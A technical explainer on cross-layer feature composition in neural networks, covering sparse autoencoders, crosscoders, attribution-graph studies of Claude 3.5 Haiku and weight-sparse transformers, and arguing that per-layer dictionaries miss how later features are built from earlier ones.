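# Cross-layer feature composition and why per-layer sparse autoencoders miss it

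## Features, layers and sparse autoencoders

In cross-layer feature composition, a neural network builds a feature at a later layer from different features at earlier layers. The topic is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. A standard tool in this field is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that breaks the activity at one place in a model into parts that people can often name. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer to list what the model represents there. Separate lists for layers 10 and 11, however, don't show how the model computed what is in the second from what is in the first.

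### What a transformer layer does

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. The vector starts as a fixed embedding of the token itself. Each layer then changes it twice, first through an attention block and then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and both changes are additions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps of layer $\ell$ as

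$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

and leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each block. The running vector $h$ is the residual stream. After 20 layers, the residual stream at a position is simply the token's embedding plus forty additions, twenty from attention and twenty from MLPs.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted mix of information from them to the stream at the current position. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by another matrix to get the vector that it adds back to the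 stream.

In the sentence "She ate a hot dog", the residual stream at "dog" starts with only the token "dog", an animal. An attention head can add the fact that the previous word was "hot", and an MLP can then combine the two to represent a food. Let $a = 1$ if the token is "dog" and $b = 1$ if the previous token is "hot", with each 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ gives 1 when both hold and 0 in the other three cases. No linear formula $\alpha a + \beta b + \gamma$ can do this, because giving 0 in those three cases requires $\gamma = 0$, then $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0$, which makes it give 0 for "hot dog" too. Building this kind of feature therefore requires a nonlinearity, which in a transformer mostly means an MLP.

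The idea of a shared stream comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), who described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that layers read from and write to. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays until another layer cancels it. They saw hints of such cancelling in MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights. A layer can also use the output of any earlier layer directly, and multiplying the earlier layer's output weights by the later layer's input weights gives the strength of that connection. *Talking Heads*, a 2024 paper that traced one mechanism in two language models, found this kind of communication in practice. The models store features in small subspaces of the residual stream, and later layers read them from there.

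### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space. The term is hard to define precisely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) discusses three working definitions without firmly committing to any. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation predict the presence of the property, and that changing the activation change the model's behaviour accordingly.

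If features are directions, the activation vector is a weighted sum of them,

$$h \approx \sum_i x_i w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ says how strongly it is present. Elhage and colleagues add a qualification that is easy to pass over. Only the step from features to activations is linear, while the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. "Hot dog, the food" may sit in the stream as a straight direction, but the number $x_i$ in front of it came out of something like the ReLU above. The sum describes how a layer stores its features and is silent on where they came from. Even as a description of storage it is an approximation, and Barez and colleagues list several kinds of representation that do not fit it.

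A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but a model may need to represent far more features than that. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. This causes interference, since reading off one feature also picks up a little of every feature that overlaps with it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$, except when both features are on and cancel. If each is on for 1% of tokens, independently of the other, both are on for one token in 10,000, and the ReLU readout captures about 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear readout captures half, however rare the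 features are. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning seldom active, and the readout is nonlinear.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Its best-known support is the polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. But Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can also arise without superposition.

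### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to recover the directions $w_i$ from activations alone, without anyone naming the features beforehand. It is one kind of dictionary, a learned set of directions from which activations are rebuilt using few directions at a time. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of non-negative numbers, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

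$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is the encoder's weight matrix, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are constant offsets, and each $d_i$ is a direction of length 1. The units $i$ are latents. Many papers call them features, but whether a latent matches a feature of the model is exactly what remains to be shown, and it helps to keep two words for the two things. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a large number of activations:

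$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. Minimising it alone would be useless, because an SAE with two latents per dimension, one for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part, can reconstruct every vector perfectly. Those latents would just relabel the original coordinates, and about half of them would be active on every token. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which pushes latents towards zero. Minimising it alone would set them all to zero. Together, the two terms favour a dictionary in which a few directions account for most of any given activation, and the constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight.

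Researchers would ideally penalise L0, the average number of latents active per token. But a count has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimise it, and the sum of the activations (the L1 penalty) is used instead. This requires every $d_i$ to have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the vector any sparser. Even with this constraint, the penalty makes activations too small. If one latent should have the value 1 and nothing else is active, the SAE minimises $(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$, which is always below 1. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK SAEs, for instance, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150 according to Barez and colleagues.

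Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512-neuron MLP of a one-layer transformer. With only one MLP layer, such a model cannot compose features across MLP layers. Researchers then applied the method to deep models one layer at a time. Gemma Scope, an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, has more than 400 SAEs, covering three places in every layer of the two smaller models. An SAE's loss contains only the activation $x$ and its reconstruction, so it does not depend on how many steps the model took to compute $x$.

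### Three ways for a feature to involve several layers

People speak of "cross-layer features" in at least three senses, and the hot dog can illustrate all of them.

Persistence means that a feature stays in the residual stream over several layers. For example, the embedding puts "this token is *dog*" into the stream before the first layer, and it will still be there at layer 10 if no layer cancels it. An SAE at each of those layers may well have a latent for this feature, even though the feature hasn't changed.

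In cross-layer composition, a model computes a feature in a later layer from different features in earlier layers. For example, a feature for "hot dog, the food" depends on a "dog" feature and a "preceded by *hot*" feature. It has to come after both, and a nonlinear step has to combine them. The model can then use the food feature to compute a later one, such as "a meal at a ball game".

Cross-layer superposition is the joint production of one feature by several layers that act almost in parallel. Suppose that the MLPs of layers 6 and 7 both detect "dog" and "preceded by *hot*" in the residual stream, and that layer 6 adds 60% of the food direction and layer 7 the remaining 40%. Layer 7 doesn't use what layer 6 added, so the two could have been one wider layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that cross-layer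 superposition should be quite natural in a model with more layers than the computation has steps. For example, the neurons of a single MLP that computes a set of new features could be divided at random among several layers. If their outputs go to a part of the stream that none of these neurons reads, the final sum is the same as before. Each feature is still spread over many neurons, as in ordinary superposition, but the neurons are in different layers.

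Composition, cross-layer superposition and persistence can occur together. Lindsey and colleagues describe a hypothetical model in which two features are present from layer $L$ onwards, the MLPs of layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into a third, and all three remain at layer $L+4$. For example, the first two features could be "dog" and "preceded by *hot*", and the third "food". Combining the first two into "food" is composition, splitting that work between two MLPs is cross-layer superposition, and the features remaining in later layers is persistence. Separate SAEs at the five layers would have 13 latents for these features, five for each of the first two and three for "food", whereas a person would count three features and one step.

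In a real model, the relations are harder to tell apart. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues compared the latents of adjacent layers statistically. They found many that pass through from the previous layer and some that are roughly Boolean combinations of earlier latents, which looks like both persistence and composition. Joint production is the hardest to establish. When a feature grows stronger over several layers, those layers may be producing it together, or one layer may have produced it outright and the next amplified it. Lindsey and colleagues raise the second possibility about their own results and say that settling it would take an analysis of the circuit itself. Multi-layer methods also differ in which relations they can capture. Crosscoders, which are dictionaries whose latents span several layers, and cross-layer transcoders, whose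 latents predict the outputs of later MLPs, make different assumptions about these relations.

The term "feature composition" can be confusing here, because much of the SAE literature uses it for something that happens inside one dictionary at one layer. If "food" and "baseball" are often active on the same tokens, an SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by giving the pair its own latent, so that one latent fires instead of two. This composed latent reflects how the dictionary represents a single activation vector, and it can appear even if the model computed the two features separately and never combined them.

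How a model computes its features matters, as well as which features it represents, because two models can represent the same features but compute them differently. Suppose one model infers food from "dog" preceded by "hot", and another infers it from "dog" preceded, somewhere, by "ate". Given "She ate a hot dog", both models represent "dog", the preceding "hot", the earlier "ate" and food at the last word, and per-layer SAEs could return the same list of features for both. Given "The vet examined a hot dog", the first model still infers food, but the second infers an overheated animal, a difference that could not have been predicted from the list. Barez and colleagues hope to learn from a model's internals, among other things, how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. Shi and colleagues put mechanistic faithfulness at the top of their scale of claims about features, and it requires an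 explanation to predict the effects, both inside the model and on its behaviour, of changes that the explanation was not fitted to. Bricken and colleagues called decomposing a model into components "just the beginning" of the work.

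## Evidence that later features are built from earlier ones

Researchers can test whether a later feature is built from earlier ones by reading the weights that connect them, or by changing the earlier features in a running model and checking whether the later one changes as predicted. Reading weights worked well in image models, where a single neuron often corresponds to a feature. In language models, most of the evidence comes from interventions, and much of it depends on learned dictionaries of features.

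### Curves, dog heads and cars in an image model

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. It has no residual stream. Each neuron applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer, so the weights between two neurons are their entire direct connection. The network applies the same weights at every place in the image, so each connection is a small grid of numbers, one for each relative position.

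Neurons in the layer mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron at its own orientation. Their main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation form a 5 by 5 grid, with positive weights along the arc of the curve and small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along that arc. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc, and the whole pattern rotates with the orientation of the later neuron. Neurons in subsequent layers use these curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces.

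The dog-head circuit spans four layers. The network detects heads facing left and right in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other, and then combines the two into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The weights also depend on position, so the network doesn't just respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck is excited by a head only on the correct side.

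A car detector in layer mixed4c has positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its receptive field and from window detectors at the top. In the next layer, the network no longer has a dedicated car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs, which is an example of superposition.

All of this evidence comes from the weights of the original network, not a substitute model. To test their interpretation, Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they believed they had found, and got units that behaved much like the originals. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later worked out the curve detection algorithm in detail and rebuilt it as an artificial network. This is strong evidence for composition in these particular circuits, but it is not quite complete. The grids leave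 out one ReLU between the two layers of curve detectors, and nobody had explained the role of many smaller weights.

The circuits are also a small selection from one model. Olah and colleagues thought most of its neurons were understandable, but they called their general claims speculative. They already saw polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, as a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections. A transformer has even more connections to untangle, because a neuron can receive input from every earlier layer. Later researchers therefore looked for connections between dictionary latents instead of neurons.

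### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone does not show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or used a memorised association between Dallas, capitals and Austin.

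In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step. They used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million latents to stand in for the model's MLPs, and computed an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output on one prompt. They then labelled the latents by hand and grouped similar ones. In the graph, "Dallas" latents activate "Texas" latents, "capital" latents activate latents that promote the names of capitals, and the two branches together activate latents that promote "Austin". The graph contains both this two-step route and a shortcut to the answer.

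The graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues had to run their tests in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. They fixed the labels and groups of latents first, then set one group at a time to a negative multiple of its normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and the later "Austin" group but left the group that promotes capitals largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting the group that promotes capitals made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

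The swap is more convincing, because damage to a model can lower the probability of an answer for many reasons. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph with "California" latents. When they inhibited the "Texas" latents on the original Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt didn't mention California. A memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not alone explain that answer, so Claude must be able to use a representation of the state to choose the capital. Some swaps needed stronger activations, particularly those that substituted a place that is not a US state.

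It is harder to say how much the two-step route normally contributes compared with the shortcut. The interventions are stronger than anything in ordinary use, and some of the agreement between graph and model is automatic. A CLT latent writes to several layers, so the researchers overwrite MLP outputs over a range of layers and prevent knock-on effects inside that range. Any effect they measure on latents in those layers therefore has to match the graph's direct effects. Only effects in later layers and on the output can contradict the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the output. A CLT can also merge steps, so whether the model goes from city to state in one step or several is a separate question.

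In another example from the same study, the model is asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. It represents the operation (opposite), the word (small) and the language largely separately. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "antonym" latents with "synonym" latents taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each of the three languages. When they replaced the latents for "small" with those for "hot", it gave an opposite of "hot", again in the right language. They could also change the language while keeping the operation and the word. These results are hard to explain unless the model combines the three at some point. But the synonym swap required six times the latents' natural activation, and one important interaction, between the antonym latents and those that promote "large", seems to work by changing where attention heads attend. The attribution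 graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it omits a crucial part of the combination.

These cases show that composition happens in a production language model, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. That fraction is the method's success rate, so composition could be more or less common. Their work on poems has the same ambiguity. Before Claude writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, latents for the sound of the rhyme activate latents for possible last words, such as "rabbit". The researchers found latents for planned words in about half the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model hadn't planned in the other poems or the CLT had failed to capture the plan.

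### Adding 36 and 59

Two-digit addition is a better place to check what a latent means, because there are few enough problems to try them all. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion methods paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers from 0 to 99, and plotted each latent's activity at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid. A latent for "the second number ends in 9" gives stripes, one for "the sum is about 92" gives a diagonal band, and one for "6 plus 9 in the last digits" gives regularly spaced points. Each plot completely describes when the latent is active on these prompts.

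Operand latents, which represent properties of one of the two numbers being added, feed lookup latents, which represent a combination of properties. Lookup latents then feed latents for properties of the sum. For 36 + 59, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the lookup latent "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digits in front, and this activates "the sum ends in 5". In parallel, latents for the approximate size of the two numbers lead to "the sum is about 92". Together, the last digit and the approximate size give the answer, 95.

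There is a mathematical reason for the stage in the middle. Suppose that a latent reads the two numbers through separate operand latents. Before its threshold, its input is

$$g(a,b) = p(a) + q(b) + c ,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

$$g(1,4) + g(2,3) = g(1,3) + g(2,4) .$$

A latent for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the latent would also fire for a sum of 4 or 6. A lookup latent avoids this problem because, like the "hot dog" neuron, it can set $p = 1$ for numbers ending in 6, $q = 1$ for numbers ending in 9 and $c = -1$. A sum latent can then take input from the lookup latents for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the constraint applies to the model's neurons as well as to the CLT. It requires an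 intermediate stage but not necessarily an extra layer, since the neurons in one MLP could do the lookup and that MLP's output could carry the sum.

Ameisen and colleagues again intervened in the original model, holding attention patterns at their normal values. Inhibiting the last-digit latents of either number suppressed the lookup latent and the later latents for a sum ending in 5, but left the path for approximate size mostly intact. Inhibiting the approximate-size latents had the opposite effect. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digits. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning predicts 92, and they warn against reading much into such numbers. The evidence that the two paths are separate is stronger than the evidence for any exact account of the arithmetic.

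Lindsey and colleagues also found the "_6 + _9" lookup latent active in an academic citation, a context very different from the prompts on which they had studied it. The model was about to predict the year of publication. The journal's volume number was 36 and the year before its founding was 1959, so the volume appeared in 1995. Replacing "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" changed the prediction to 1998. Most of the effect went through the sum latents, as in ordinary addition. The model seems to reuse a feature built from two last digits wherever a text requires their sum, though how it detects that a citation requires addition remains unexplained.

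Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the weights between latents, which are the same on every prompt. Among latents active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts, most connections made sense given the two plots, and they ran from operands through lookups to sums. This extends the finding from one problem to two-digit addition in general, but the weights belong to the CLT, not to the language model itself. The method works much less well over the full set of latents, because latents that never fire together can have large weights between them. An earlier study of individual neurons by Nikankin and colleagues provides some independent support, since it also found that language models add with a collection of partial heuristics.

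### New features in the output of one MLP

The experiments on Dallas and addition start from a behaviour and work backwards. In the 2024 note that introduced crosscoders, Lindsey and colleagues started from a single MLP and tried to separate what it computes from what was already in the residual stream. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before the MLP and on the MLP's output. Each latent reads only from the stream before the MLP but has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding the stream and one for rebuilding the output. If the output direction accounts for nearly all of the two directions' combined length, the latent is needed only for rebuilding the output.

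The latents fell into three clear groups: some rebuild only the stream before the MLP, some rebuild only the MLP's output, and some rebuild both. Lindsey and colleagues describe those that rebuild only the MLP's output as newly computed. To find what such a latent is made from, they multiplied its encoder direction by the decoder directions of the other latents and weighted the results by how active those latents were. One newly computed latent fires on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Each of its strongest inputs fires on one such word in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues say that new latents are often abstractions over specific inputs in this way, but they call this observation anecdotal and their note preliminary.

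They read these connections from the crosscoder's weights and did not report changing a specific word's feature in the model to see whether "uniqueness" changed too. The example is also a different kind of composition from "hot dog". A token can be only one word at a time, so if each word has its own feature, the sum of those features is 1 when any of the words is present and 0 otherwise. A later layer could read "one of these words" from the stream and would need a nonlinear step only to remove interference. So even when the crosscoder uses a latent only for the MLP's output, the information may have been available before the MLP. Latents that reconstruct both the stream before the MLP and the MLP's output have a direction for each. These two directions are only slightly similar on average, and the similarity varies a lot. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that the MLP passes many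 features on unchanged but along a different direction. A change of direction from one layer to the next is therefore not enough to show composition.

### Models trained to have few connections

Most of this evidence about language models relies on a dictionary, which may add structure of its own. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues avoided this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training small language models whose own neurons and weights are easier to interpret. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

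The models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two completions, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that still did well when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit and keeping the rest of the network severely damaged performance, so by this measure the circuits are both sufficient and necessary.

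The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines the closing mark. The prediction depends on two features from an earlier layer, and each connection is an actual weight of the model.

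Another model predicts whether a list closes with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, which estimates how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 turns this estimate into a yes-or-no signal for a nested list. If the model takes an average, a long list should dilute the signal, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should raise it. Gao and colleagues tried both, and the model made the predicted mistakes. The dilution attack worked on both the pruned circuit and the complete model, and it also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. I think this is better evidence than a good score on the original task, because the explanation correctly predicted errors on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit.

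A third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value, and a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The layer 6 head can do this only because the layer 4 head copied the name there. Gao and colleagues are less certain of the details of this circuit.

They chose these three tasks for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day of a researcher's work. The larger doubt is whether ordinary models build features in the same way. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and Barez and colleagues still describe it as a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations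 and those of a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, that model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense model represents similar features, but they are preliminary and don't show that it computes them by the same steps.

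Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, made the activations sparse instead of the weights. They trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which at most 8 are active at any token. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons keeps 95% of that probability when the researchers set all other MLP neurons to zero. Neurons in the first layer respond to single words such as "for" and "something", neurons in the first two layers respond to hunger and to a named character, and neurons in the last three promote verbs and finally "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to minus five times its activation made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely.

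They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. On 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability, and the median was 12. This is a somewhat better indication of how common small circuits are than a single worked example, but only in a very small model and for one word at a time. The circuits are also incomplete. Removing the 11 neurons in the circuit for "eat" still left the word with a fifth of its original probability, and the search covered only MLP neurons, so the circuits leave out whatever attention contributes.

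A circuit for one task also doesn't show what its connections do on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore sampled nonzero MLP weights without choosing a behaviour first. They set one weight at a time to zero in the model itself, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance. Restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of all positions and hold up on ten new samples of text.

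By this standard, 15% of the sampled weights were interpretable in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% in another sparse model trained on simple stories. The figures were 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as the story model and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. Sparse training makes individual connections easier to understand, but even in models designed to be interpretable, most connections had no short rule that stayed accurate on new text. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't identify which features the weight connects, so the 15% figure doesn't estimate how many features the model builds from earlier ones.

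## Why a dictionary trained on one layer misses the construction

An SAE for layer 11 learns from the activations of layer 11 and nothing else. If researchers train one for each of a model's $L$ layers, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \mathcal{L}_\ell(\theta_\ell)$$

where $\theta_\ell$ stands for the weights of the SAE at layer $\ell$. Each SAE's weights appear in only one term, so training all the SAEs together is no different from training each on its own. Suppose that two dictionaries describe layer 11 equally well, but in one of them each latent depends on three latents from layer 10, and in the other on three hundred. Both have the same loss, even though the one with few dependencies would be far more useful for explaining how the model got from layer 10 to layer 11.

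The loss also doesn't measure how the model computes its activations, so the two models that infer food from different clues could have the same latents. Sparsity may still happen to pick out the units that a model computes with, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does.

### Thirteen latents for three features

The mildest consequence is duplication. In the hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, per-layer SAEs need 13 latents because "dog" and "preceded by *hot*" are each present at five layers and "food" at the last three. Ten of the graph's 14 connections only mean that a feature is still there at the next layer (four for "dog", four for "preceded by *hot*" and two for "food"). The other four come from the two MLPs that compute "food", each of which adds one connection from "dog" and one from "preceded by *hot*". An ideal description would have three latents and two connections.

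This redundancy grows with the depth of the model, even if the computation has no more steps. A feature that persists over 30 layers takes up 30 latents and 29 connections. Someone who traces "food" back from the last layer will mostly find "food" at the layer before, and has to recognise it as the same feature to know that the connection isn't a step in the computation. Each SAE numbers its latents independently, so the numbering doesn't show which latents match.

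The copies may not be exact. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent, such as one for punctuation marks, with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. It cites a finding by Leask and colleagues that when an SAE doubles in size, only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts, while the rest represent much the same concepts more sparsely. If the SAE at layer 10 has one latent for punctuation and the SAE at layer 11 has three, layer 11 may appear to have learned to tell punctuation marks apart when only the dictionary has changed.

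### What happens between two dictionaries

Between the SAEs at layers 10 and 11 there is a complete transformer layer. Leave out attention and normalisation, and let $d_i$ be the decoder direction of latent $i$ at layer 10 and $e_j$ the encoder direction of latent $j$ at layer 11. If the activation $f_i$ of latent $i$ increases slightly, the input to latent $j$ changes at the rate

$$e_j \cdot d_i \;+\; e_j \cdot W_{\text{out}}\, G(h)\, W_{\text{in}}\, d_i$$

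where $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's input and output weights. The part before the plus sign is constant. It measures how much latent $j$ picks up from latent $i$ directly through the residual stream. The part after it goes through the MLP, and $G(h)$ is a matrix that lets through the neurons that are active and blocks the others. Which neurons are active depends on the whole stream $h$, and so on every other latent that is active at the time. No single number can therefore describe the connection from $i$ to $j$.

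The "hot dog" neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, is a small example of this. Switching on "dog" changes its output by 1 if the previous word is "hot" and by 0 if it isn't. The average effect, 0.5, is wrong in both cases.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that an SAE with a purely additive decoder can't represent both basic features and their nonlinear compositions, so they add interaction terms to the decoder. However, a model can store the result of a nonlinear step as an ordinary direction, and an SAE can give that direction its own latent. A dictionary could then contain "dog", "preceded by *hot*" and "food", and omit only the fact that "food" depends on the other two. Interaction terms can describe a dependence among features at one layer, but they don't show whether an earlier MLP computed it.

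Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effect of removing a latent depends on context. They removed one latent at a time from the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, in many contexts, and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. Removing a given latent always changes the stream along the same direction, $-d_i$. If the rest of the model were one fixed linear map, the scores would always change along the same direction too, but they rarely did in any of the three kinds of SAE they tested.

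The pattern depended on the kind of latent. Latents associated with stored facts, such as the country a city is in, more often had effects that stayed within a few directions. Latents associated with operations on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, had effects that mostly scattered, which makes sense because removing a "copy" latent should affect a different word in each prompt. Such latents can still have large effects. In one task, the prompt assigns a label to each group of words and the model has to give the right label. Removing nine latents together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other latents that were about as active left it at 94% on average. Even when a latent has a clear label and a large effect, predicting what it does next can therefore require knowing the rest of the context.

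Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, asked whether the effects of several latents add up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents at one token, removed different subsets of them, and measured a behaviour such as the model's preference for the correct verb form. They then fitted a formula that gives each latent a fixed effect and sums these effects, and measured the share of the variation in behaviour that the best such formula leaves unexplained. This share is 0 if the effects add up perfectly. For the "hot dog" neuron, with all four combinations of inputs equally common, the best additive formula is $a/2 + b/2 - 1/4$. It is off by 1/4 for every combination, and the unexplained share is one third.

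In 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the median unexplained share was between 0.015 and 0.082, so the effects of these latents were much closer to additive than those of the inputs to a single AND gate. The SAE latents also left a smaller share unexplained than random rotations of the same 16 directions in all 18 cases. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, for example, the share was 0.02 for the latents and 0.12 for the rotations. SAE latents are therefore comparatively good units for describing effects on behaviour.

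But these figures come from layers 21 to 24, in the later part of each model. At layers 8 and 9, the unexplained share was between 0.11 and 0.32. Ma and colleagues note that the difference between early and late layers could be due to the SAEs or to the larger amount of computation that follows an early layer. The random rotations showed the same trend in eight of nine comparisons, so at least part of it comes from the remaining layers. One exception to the trend was a simple copying task in Llama 3.1 8B, where the share was higher at layer 27 than at layer 8. The effects also usually came closer to adding up when Ma and colleagues removed only half of each latent's contribution.

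Another of their experiments is closer to cross-layer composition. They took 16 published steering directions, each for a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B between layers 12 and 30, and added them to the model in 1,024 combinations. A formula that gave each direction a fixed effect left 64% of the variation in multiple-choice accuracy unexplained, and including an effect for each pair of directions reduced this to 39%. Here, a direction added at layer 12 changes the stream that later directions are added to, so it isn't surprising that the individual effects predict less. Some of the unexplained variation is also error from fitting a limited sample.

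These measurements are of the model's output, not of latents at the next layer. The output can depend almost additively on 16 latents even if one intermediate feature is a strict AND of two of them, as long as that feature contributes little to the output. The results therefore show that context matters, but not how many later features the model computes by combining earlier ones.

### A computation scattered over many layers

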